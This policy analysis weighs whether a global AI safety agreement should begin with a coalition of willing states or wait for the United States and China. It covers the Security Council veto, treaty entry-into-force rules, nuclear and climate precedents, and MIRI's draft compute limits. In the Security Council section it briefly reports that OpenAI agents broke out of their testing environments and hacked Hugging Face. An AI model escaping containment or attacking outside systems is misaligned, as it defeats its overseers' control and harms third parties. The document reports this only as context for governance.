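# Building a Global AI Safety Agreement Outside the UN Security Council: Step by Step with Many States, or with the Great Powers' Consent First

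## The Security Council, the veto and the two routes to an agreement

An international AI safety agreement would be a treaty under which governments accept binding limits on the most dangerous kinds of AI development within their borders. No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a state may build or allow, but researchers have drafted many proposals since 2023. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that most would regulate any model whose training takes more than a threshold amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs). The proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could build models, and a few add a third above which nobody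 could. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work, is at the far end of the scale.

Researchers want these rules to be international because the supply chain for AI chips crosses many borders, the harms would too, and competing states may neglect safety. The same facts make consent a problem. An agreement without the United States and China would leave out the two states whose developers lead in advanced AI, but waiting for both to consent could delay an agreement indefinitely.

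On the superpowers-first route, no agreement starts until the United States and China have consented or, in a stricter version, until all five permanent members of the UN Security Council have. On the coalition-first route, willing states start an agreement among themselves and leave it open for the AI superpowers to join. The Council matters to both routes because it is the only body that could impose such rules on states that never agreed to them, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

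### Binding decisions and the veto

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN members vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. The General Assembly can only recommend action to governments.

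The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then call for provisional measures to keep the situation from getting worse (Article 40), order states to impose economic sanctions or cut communications and diplomatic ties (Article 41), and, if those would not be enough, authorise military force (Article 42). The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. The Council decides what counts as one, and nothing in the text rules out an AI system. According to *Aware but Unwired*, a 2026 paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, how AI bears on such a finding is still largely unexplored.

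The Council has used these powers to make general rules before. In 2004 it adopted resolution 1540, which obliges all states to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups. A single vote imposed that duty, and no parliament had to ratify it. A similar resolution on AI would bind every government at once, which no treaty can do.

The obstacle is Article 27 of the UN Charter, which sets the Security Council's voting rules. The United Nations' *Voting System* explains that procedural decisions need nine votes, while all other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". If all five permanent members support such a decision, they need only four of the ten elected members, but a no vote from one permanent member defeats it even if the other fourteen members vote in favour. By long practice, a permanent member's abstention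 does not block a resolution. The power to block is called the veto, though the Charter never uses the word, and the five permanent members are the veto-holders.

Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, but not from decisions under Chapter VII. So the United States could veto sanctions over the conduct of an American AI laboratory, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, would have removed the veto over punishments for this reason.

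The veto matters more than the number of vetoes suggests. American Model United Nations' *Understanding the Security Council Veto* explains that the five permanent members cast vetoes fairly rarely because most drafts that lack their support never reach a final vote. A binding resolution on AI would most likely be abandoned during drafting.

### What the Council has done on AI

No veto can block a Council meeting, because holding one is a procedural matter, and meetings are most of what the Council has produced on AI. The United Kingdom convened the first formal one in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024. South Korea chaired a third, an open debate, in September 2025. Before that debate, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, described members as divided over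 whether the subject belonged there. Some wanted the Council to anticipate new threats, while others preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums, and Russia in particular did not want the Council to pre-empt them. Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025) reported that the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said at the debate that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

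The meeting of 23 September 2026 was more relevant to a safety agreement. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In July, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

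The invited speakers made fairly modest proposals. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

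Even so, the five veto-holders did not line up. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report, summarised all five positions:

- France urged states to write rules together within the UN and to build a global mechanism for governing AI.
- The United Kingdom stressed safety and openness from AI companies.
- China called for solidarity, with equal weight on development and security.
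- The United States said that rapid progress was no reason to press pause.
- Russia said that each state should decide on controls for itself, and that any dialogue should rest on consensus among governments.

China is less hostile to international oversight of AI than the United States, the other AI superpower. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) notes that China does not oppose such oversight within the UN. But the United States or Russia could still veto a binding resolution, and both countries' positions make one unlikely.

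The Council took a small organisational step on 18 November, when an informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Security Council Report (2026) had recommended such a group. Six days later, at an open debate on conflict resolution and new technology, Secretary-General António Guterres told members that they had a special duty to keep competition over such technologies from destabilising international peace. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for common baselines for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and for a multilateral framework with independent oversight. Guterres said states should build this cooperation through the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel, both of which the General Assembly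 set up.

The Security Council's debates on AI do not bind any state. A dedicated Council body on AI would need a consensus among the permanent members that does not exist, as *Aware but Unwired* concludes. The paper argues that the debates are still useful because states that repeat phrases such as "meaningful human control" year after year contribute to customary international law and make some positions harder to defend. That may well help whoever drafts a treaty later, but custom of this sort seems unlikely ever to set a compute threshold such as 10²⁵ FLOP or provide inspectors to check it.

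### Making a treaty without the Council

Any group of states can agree on a treaty and bind themselves to it without the Security Council's approval. The UN Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, but this is only a filing requirement.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that an obligation arises only if the parties intend to create it and the outside state expressly accepts it in writing. If sixty states agreed to cap the size of AI training runs, but the United States and China did not join, the cap would not apply to laboratories in California or Hangzhou.

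The consent rule restrains a coalition less than it seems to, because it applies only to legal duties. Within their existing trade commitments, members can still decide what they sell, whom they let into their markets and whose chips they service. If a member stops exporting a machine that chipmakers need, laboratories in other countries may have less computing power, even though their governments have accepted no obligations. Members would have to enforce such rules themselves, since a veto-holder can block Council sanctions against itself.

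Negotiators can also recreate vetoes outside the Council. One way is through an entry-into-force clause, which specifies which states, or how many, must ratify a treaty before it binds anyone. If the clause names a particular state, that state can hold up the whole treaty. Another way is to negotiate by consensus. The UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons work this way, and in November 2026 around 100 countries pushed there to negotiate a binding instrument but failed, Global Issues reports.

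### Vetoes and chips in different hands

Discussions of a global agreement often use "the great powers" to mean both the five states that hold the veto and the two AI superpowers. The five hold the veto as the victors of 1945. Both AI superpowers are among them, but the ability to train the largest models has little to do with the Charter. Only a handful of actors have trained frontier models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* (2026), the first assessment by the UN's scientific panel on AI.

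Russia can veto any Council resolution on AI, although it has no leading developer to restrain. France and the United Kingdom have serious AI industries, but their companies are much smaller than the American and Chinese ones. Waiting for all five permanent members to agree therefore gives Russia leverage over a technology in which it is not a leader, and brings little additional computing power under the agreement. This is a strong reason to treat the two versions of the superpowers-first route separately.

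Other states have no veto but do have considerable practical power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory used with them, and Japanese companies supply much of the specialised equipment and chemicals. Scholefield and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, note that computing hardware is unusually well suited to regulation because it is physical and its supply chain is concentrated. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are middle powers, meaning states with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the AI superpowers alone. Taiwan has similar economic weight, but it has no UN seat and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it would probably have to take part through something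 other than ordinary ratification.

### Who joins first, and how fast the obligations come

People who call for a "step-by-step" agreement may want a few states to start and others to follow, or they may want light obligations at first and heavier ones later. These choices are independent. For example, two superpowers could begin with a hotline and work up to inspections, while a dozen middle powers could accept a full ban among themselves on the first day.

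An agreement is incremental if it adds members, obligations or both in stages. It is single-step if its drafters settle members and obligations in one bargain before anything takes effect. The coalition-first route always adds members in stages, but it can introduce obligations either all at once or in stages.

| | Obligations at once | Obligations in stages |
|---|---|---|
| **AI superpowers first** | The MIRI draft agreement | The US–China deal on AI incidents, if later duties build on it |
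| **Willing coalition first** | The middle-power ASI agreement | The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI |

The left-hand column lists the two most demanding proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, drafted an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would limit AI training from the start. Under the middle-power ASI agreement, a coalition of middle powers would renounce dangerous AI research and then press the superpowers to join.

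The right-hand column is a looser fit. The deal on AI incidents is real, but the Center on International Cooperation calls it narrow, and whether it becomes a first stage depends on what the United States and China do next. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its convention for signature in 2024. The convention is a framework convention, a treaty of general duties and procedures to which states can later add specific binding protocols, and states outside Europe may join. However, it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on training. There is no treaty aimed specifically at ASI in that cell yet.

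### Effectiveness and legitimacy

An agreement's effectiveness is how much it lowers the risk from dangerous AI compared with what would have happened without it. Compliance is a poor measure of effectiveness, because if 150 states that train no large models promise not to train them, compliance will be perfect but the risk will hardly fall. Effectiveness depends on depth (how much the agreement demands of its members), breadth (how many members it has) and which states join. An agreement can also increase the risk if strict rules inside a coalition drive researchers and investment towards a holdout, which is a state that stays outside the agreement but whose conduct the agreement's aim depends on.

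Legitimacy is the belief among states and publics that a body has the right to make rules, because of how it decides or what it achieves. The Council is weak on how it decides, since its permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, as the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* observes. A coalition's weakness is its narrow membership. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) draws on earlier scholarship that treats multilateralism as inclusive, principled dialogue, distinct from small clubs and coalitions of the willing. By that standard, a founding group of a dozen states has to admit others on fair terms to become multilateral.

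The two measures can conflict. A pact between the United States and China might reduce the risk more than any other single act, but the other 191 members of the UN would have had no vote on it. The measures also affect each other over time. Governments obey a rule more readily when they accept its makers' right to set it, and a body that everyone respects will soon lose that respect if training runs keep growing.

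## Whose consent is needed before an agreement can start

Treaty drafters decide whose consent they need when they write the entry-into-force rule. They take the superpowers-first route if the rule names the United States and China, and the coalition-first route if it requires only a number of ratifications, such as twenty from any states. Many treaties mix the two approaches. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by three named states and forty others, while the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer required ratification by eleven states that together consumed two-thirds of the chemicals it covered.

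### The arithmetic of unanimous consent

Suppose that n states must all accept a treaty before it starts, and that each accepts with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the treaty starts is then pⁿ. If each state is 80% likely to accept, the chance is 64% for two states and 33% for five, so requiring all five veto-holders instead of just the two AI superpowers roughly halves the chance. A treaty that needs 44 states has only a 41% chance of starting, even if each state is 98% likely to accept.

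An agreement is much more likely to start if it can do so despite a few refusals. If 13 states are each 80% likely to accept, the chance that all 13 accept is about 5%, but the chance that at least nine accept is about 90%.

These figures are only a starting point, because states do not decide independently. Governments watch each other, and when their acceptances move together, the chance of success is higher than pⁿ. If every state copies one leader, it rises to p. Bargaining can lower the chance. If the treaty cannot start without a particular state, that state can ask for concessions in return for ratifying, and its ratification becomes more valuable as others ratify. If several states hold back for this reason, the chance can fall below pⁿ. The table shows how much the chance can vary even if each state's own probability stays fixed.

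| States that must all accept | Chance that each accepts | All accept, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 64% | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 33% | 0% | 80% |
| 44 | 98% | 41% | 12% | 98% |

A demanding rule can also raise p. A government that fears being the only one to slow down can ratify safely if nothing binds it until its rival has ratified too. This is probably the best argument for naming the United States and China in an AI treaty. But either country could then keep everyone else's obligations from taking effect. Drafters could reduce this problem by attaching the condition only to the most demanding duties. Members might, for example, share incident reports and accept inspections from the first day, while a cap on training would take effect only after both superpowers had ratified.

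### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan was an attempt to get the great powers' consent to strict controls on nuclear weapons when only one state had them. In January 1946, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the eleven states then on the Security Council and Canada, to propose how to control atomic energy. A group of American officials and scientists under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal finished a detailed plan by March. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the group thought that inspections alone would not be enough. It wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself.

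President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, and Baruch changed it first. His speech to the Commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in full in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or manage all atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. The plan would take effect in stages, and the United States would reveal most of its technical knowledge only after states had ratified the treaty.

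Baruch's most controversial change was to remove the Security Council veto over punishments. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the Commission.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council would oversee the system with the veto intact. The United States was never going to disarm on those terms, but the Soviet Union also had good reason to dislike the stages of the Baruch Plan. They began with a survey of Soviet resources, when the United States would have disclosed little and could still make bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process halfway through without losing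 much.

Abolishing the veto, as Baruch wanted, would have prevented a permanent member that had joined the treaty and then broken it from voting down its own punishment. But the treaty would still have needed Soviet consent to be useful. If the Soviet Union had never ratified it, it would have had no obligations to break, and the United States would not have given up its bombs while its main rival was free to build some.

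### Did the veto kill the plan?

People often blame the veto for the Baruch Plan's failure. The activist Rufo Guerreschi wrote in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence* (2024) that the need for every veto-holder's approval had made the plan impossible. The historian David Holloway also says in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that the plan was not adopted because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, though he gives deeper reasons as well. The voting record does not fit the simple explanation that the veto blocked the plan very well.

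The vote that most accounts refer to took place in the Atomic Energy Commission on 30 December 1946. A cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent home that evening shows that the Commission approved its report to the Security Council by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe wrongly place the vote in the Council, and they treat the abstentions as an effective veto. The report recommended a control treaty open to all UN members, in which the veto would not apply to the control authority's work. Gromyko objected that this amounted to revising the Charter. He also complained that the report did not place the control system within the Security Council, and that a ban on atomic weapons should have come first.

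Baruch lost some goodwill among allies over his stand on the veto. Time's *Atomic Age the Inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil still backed Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. Even so, all five voted for the report.

The Security Council could not settle the matter and sent it back to the Commission in March 1947. According to Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, the Commission issued a second report that September and a third in May 1948, in which it admitted a stalemate. The Soviet Union cast its veto only after that, on 22 June 1948. Nine Council members voted to approve the Commission's main findings and recommendations as the basis for a control system, while the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against.

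The United States had expected the resolution to fail. Eleven days earlier, the State Department's telegram of instructions, *501.BC Atomic/6–1148*, had called Soviet approval an "unlikely event" and told the American delegation to use the debate to expose the weakness of the Soviet proposals. If the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution, another member was to propose sending the reports to the General Assembly, and the Americans would treat this as a procedural step that could not be vetoed. Canada made the proposal, and the Council approved it by nine votes to none.

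The General Assembly approved the majority's plan in November 1948 by 40 votes to 6, but the vote was not binding and the Soviet government still opposed the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November. The Soviet veto in 1948 had blocked only an endorsement of the Commission's reports. Even with that endorsement, states would still have had to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

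The Soviet Union would probably have refused even if Baruch had not challenged the veto. Holloway notes that in August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, as long as it stayed within the Security Council system. That is some evidence that the veto mattered to him, but Holloway thinks the Soviet government also had propaganda reasons to offer a coherent alternative. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US Department of Energy history, calls the UN debate a debate "in name only", in which neither side showed any inclination to change its position.

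Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. By mid-1946 the American government had also lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the veto probably had no strategic value, since the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. If this is right, Baruch used a lot of political capital on a clause that would have added little to enforcement. In 1957 states settled for a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency.

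This is only one case, and AI differs from nuclear weapons in important ways, including that private companies lead its development and that it is already in use around the world. But the dispute over stages could easily happen again. If a treaty made Chinese laboratories declare their chips and data centres before American ones had to slow down, China would have the same objection that the Soviet Union had in 1946.

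### The Test-Ban Treaty and the Kyoto Protocol

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, has an unusually strict rule for entering into force. It lists 44 states that had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the final negotiations, and all 44 must ratify. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996. By 2025, 178 states had ratified it, but nine of the 44 were not among them, so it is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

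India's case shows how requiring a particular state's ratification can backfire. In June 1996 India said that it would not sign the nuclear test ban treaty. Britain, China and Russia still insisted that the treaty could not take effect without India, because they did not want to give up testing while India remained free to test. India called this requirement an infringement of its sovereignty and blocked agreement on the text at the Geneva negotiations, so Australia took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Their tests also illustrate why the assumption that states decide independently fails.

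Even without entering into force, the treaty has been fairly successful. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996, but only about ten between then and 2025, six of them by North Korea. The signatories pay for a preparatory organisation in Vienna, which has built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring facilities. That network detected all six North Korean tests. It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed to the decline, since the United States, Russia and Britain had already stopped testing before it opened for signature.

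No state can demand an on-site inspection until the missing ratifications bring the treaty into force. When American officials suggested in 2019 that Russia was probably conducting very small tests, nobody could send inspectors to find out.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, needed 55 parties to enter into force, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The rule did not name any state. The United States accounted for 36% of those emissions, which was not enough to block the protocol alone. But when President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, Russia gained a veto, because it accounted for 17% and the remaining industrialised countries had less than 47%.

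Russia made good use of its leverage over the Kyoto Protocol. At a conference in Marrakesh in 2001, the other parties nearly doubled the credit that Russia could claim for managing its forests, from about 18 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia ratified the protocol in November, and it entered into force in February 2005, just over seven years after negotiators adopted it.

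All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first round of targets, from 2008 to 2012, complied, although nine had to buy credits to do so. Much of the fall in their emissions came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc before the protocol existed. World carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, mostly in developing countries, whose emissions the protocol did not limit.

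Requiring only a set number of states can also delay an agreement, as happened in the Kyoto Protocol's second round. The Doha Amendment, which set targets for 2013 to 2020, needed acceptance from three-quarters of the parties, or 144 states, most of which had no targets under it. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

Whether a treaty enters into force is a poor guide to what it achieves. The Kyoto Protocol took effect without the United States, but it covered too small a share of emissions to stop the global rise. Most of the states that matter to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty have acted as if it were in force, though it never has been.

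A rule like Kyoto's would also work differently for AI, because the United States hosts well over half of the world's known AI computing power. A treaty that needed members with 55% of that power to take effect would give the United States a veto without naming it. Drafters who wanted to begin without the United States would have to set a much lower threshold, or measure something in which other states have a larger share, such as the production of chipmaking equipment.

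### An open assembly for AI

Guerreschi's proposal for AI takes its entry-into-force rule from the US Constitution. Under the Articles of Confederation, the thirteen American states could change the terms of their union only if all of them agreed, and in 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked a national import duty. Five states met in Annapolis in 1786 and called for a larger convention, which wrote the Constitution in Philadelphia the next year. The Constitution would take effect once nine states ratified it, and it would bind only the states that did.

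Guerreschi and Savio proposed a similar process in *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention* (March 2024). As few as seven states from different parts of the world would design a constituent assembly to write a founding charter. They would then recruit dozens more states and convene the assembly. The charter would become binding once 65% of the participating states had ratified it. The United States and China could join at any time, possibly with somewhat more voting power than other members.

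That June, Guerreschi accepted that the AI superpowers, and probably all five veto-holders, would have to take part eventually, but argued that their approval "should be the end goal and not the starting point". His *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* proposed giving the first seven states temporary economic and political advantages to attract members in the meantime. Participating states would also share in a new public–private AI laboratory costing at least $15 billion. Votes in the assembly would initially depend on population and GDP.

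One of the June additions would allow the United States and China to join only together. This would reassure each of them that the other was not gaining an advantage by staying out. But it works against the rest of the plan, because either country could keep the other out, and Guerreschi wanted the assembly to avoid that kind of veto. If China were ready to join and the United States were not, the coalition would have to turn China away.

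The American precedent is also weaker than it looks. The thirteen states already had a common government and had recently fought a war together. Nine states were enough to start the union, but when New Hampshire became the ninth to ratify in June 1788, few people thought the union could work without Virginia and New York, which had not yet ratified. Both did so within about five weeks. An AI coalition could not count on the United States and China to join so soon after it started.

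### The turn to the United States and China

In July 2024, Guerreschi announced the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which would bring together non-governmental organisations first and states later (*Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*). In January 2025, Guerreschi still argued that the world could not rely on the United States and China to define the treaty, partly because other states would refuse to follow strict rules they had not helped to write (*Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*).

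Over the following year, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI shifted from engaging with many states to persuading people who influence President Trump, a change it describes in its funding updates as a "major strategic pivot". It now wants a treaty led by the United States and China. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also proposes a treaty led by those two countries.

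Guerreschi explained the new position in early 2026, writing that even a perfect treaty signed by 100 nations would not matter unless the United States and China signed it too. He had already accepted in 2024 that both would have to join eventually, but he now thought that Xi Jinping was unlikely to accept a treaty started and led by other states, that Trump certainly would not, and that there was little time left to find out. This prediction may be right, but neither superpower had turned down an invitation from the coalition.

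The change of strategy is only weak evidence against the coalition-first route. In June 2024 Guerreschi reported meetings with several interested states, mostly in Africa, and formal interest from a regional organisation with more than 30 members, but he did not name any state that had joined. By its own count, the coalition had received $70,000 by late 2026, and it had one full-time director and no office. Its experience suggests that such a small organisation could not persuade seven governments to begin. A middle power with its own diplomats and something to offer other states might do much better, but none has tried this plan.

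The new strategy has not yet produced a treaty either. The coalition reports more than 85 contacts from a tour of the United States in October 2025, and working channels to four of the twelve "power brokers" it wants to reach. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they recognised a shared interest in keeping dangerous AI models away from non-state groups. But it was unclear whether verifiable treaties would follow, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (2026). The Center for American Progress advised readers not to expect a treaty from the two governments' September dialogue on AI.

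China has also shown that it will start an international organisation without waiting for the United States. In July 2026 it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries, as Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* reports. The organisation is meant to give developing countries a larger role in AI governance, a goal that is much easier to agree on than a limit on training.

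## Agreements that begin with the United States and China

The argument for starting with the United States and China is that an agreement without them would leave most of the danger in place. Guerreschi now makes this argument too. It is also the basis of the most detailed draft treaty on ASI so far, which MIRI published in November 2025.

### The weakest-link argument

Economists call something a weakest-link good if everyone's share of it depends on the smallest contribution. For example, a sea wall protects an island only as well as its lowest section does. Preventing ASI would work the same way if one dangerous system, built anywhere, could harm everybody. The world would then face ASI as soon as any developer built it.

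Scher and colleagues estimate in the MIRI draft that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The table uses similar gaps. Suppose American developers would build ASI in 3 years, Chinese developers in 3.5 and developers in a third country in 5.5, and that nobody else could do it for 10 years. Suppose also nobody speeds up or slows down when others stop.

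| Who stops | First ASI arrives after | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 years | None |
| Every state except the United States and China | 3 years | None |
| The United States alone | 3.5 years | 6 months |
| The United States and China | 5.5 years | 2.5 years |
| The United States, China and the third country | 10 years | 7 years |

An agreement among all the other states gains no time here, because the Americans still finish in three years. But once the two leaders have stopped, the third country's participation gains another 4.5 years. Under the weakest-link argument, the leaders' participation is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

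The argument fails if outsiders control something the leaders need. Suppose that American and Chinese developers both need another generation of chips to build ASI, and that a coalition including the Netherlands stops supplying the machines needed to make those chips. If this delays both leaders by two years, the first ASI arrives after five years instead of three. Without either country signing an agreement, the coalition gains almost as much time as a US–China halt would.

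A coalition could gain only so much this way. The leaders would keep the chips they already have and get more out of them over time. According to a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that pace, the same chips would do the work of nine times as many after two years. The United States could also retaliate, since the Dutch machines contain American components.

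The weakest-link argument also has less force for dangers that add up across developers. If five developers each have a 5% chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 23%. Stopping any two of them lowers it to about 14%, even if neither is one of the two leaders. An agreement without the United States and China could therefore reduce some of the risk from accidents and misuse, even if it did nothing to delay ASI.

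### What the MIRI draft would do

The MIRI draft would give most of the authority to an Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. The Council would set policy, adopt a budget funded by its members, and appoint the head of a technical body that would run the agreement day to day. The Council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council could add members later, and Scher and colleagues expect that states with significant power or specific leverage over AI might join.

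The main limits apply to training runs.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

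These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, three times the proposed cap, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. People could go on using those models, but the 10²³ limit is meant to stop developers from greatly improving them. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology, unless a Council member objected.

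A cap on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. Each member would therefore have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and move it into a facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a prohibited run on an undeclared one would be possible but impractical.

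Limits on computation would gradually become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with fewer operations, so the draft would also ban research that advances towards ASI. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea but think it is necessary here.

The draft does not need every state to sign. Scher and colleagues think that a halt has to cover all countries, but that a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could bring in the other potential developers or suppress their work. They expect most states to join because of the two countries' influence and because members would get security and access to AI infrastructure. Members would not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. If a non-member still tried to build ASI, members could impose sanctions and eventually take direct action to disrupt the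 project.

This is plausible for most states, which have no way to make advanced chips, but less convincing for states that supply them. The technical body would have to monitor chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and Taiwan could not easily join a treaty that China helps to lead. Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear arrangement in which Taiwan accepts international inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

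The United States would also have to reverse its policy on AI chips. It now restricts sales to China in order to stay ahead, but the draft would normally let members sell chips to each other as long as the technical body tracked the sale.

### Reaching the full agreement in stages

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Appendix C of the draft sets out a staged path, starting with measures to build confidence and make each side's activities more transparent, and ending with the full set of limits. The superpowers-first route can therefore add obligations gradually, even though it requires the United States and China to join first.

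The United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear arms control in this way. In 1963 they set up a hotline and agreed with Britain to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where tests were hard to detect. In 1972 they froze the number of their missile launchers, and in 1974 they agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was the first to let each side regularly inspect the other's missile sites.

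Getting from the hotline to those inspections took 24 years. Governments may have less time with AI. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. A staged agreement on AI would probably need dates or triggers for each new stage, to keep the two governments from stopping after the easy ones.

Stages can also help a state cheat. In its notes on chip clusters, the MIRI draft considers a timetable in which members would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100s in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. The later deadline would give inspectors time to prepare for the smaller sites, which are harder to find, but it would also give a dishonest government more time to hide chips in them.

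### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main precedent for an agreement that two superpowers write and other states then join. Ireland proposed the idea at the UN in 1958, but American and Soviet negotiators did most of the drafting. They disagreed for years about whether NATO allies, above all West Germany, could share control of nuclear weapons. After the United States dropped its plan for a joint NATO nuclear force, the two governments presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

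Other states did change the text. The drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons wanted a binding commitment. The next version, in January 1968, included what became Article VI, which obliges every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty that June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it entered into force in March 1970.

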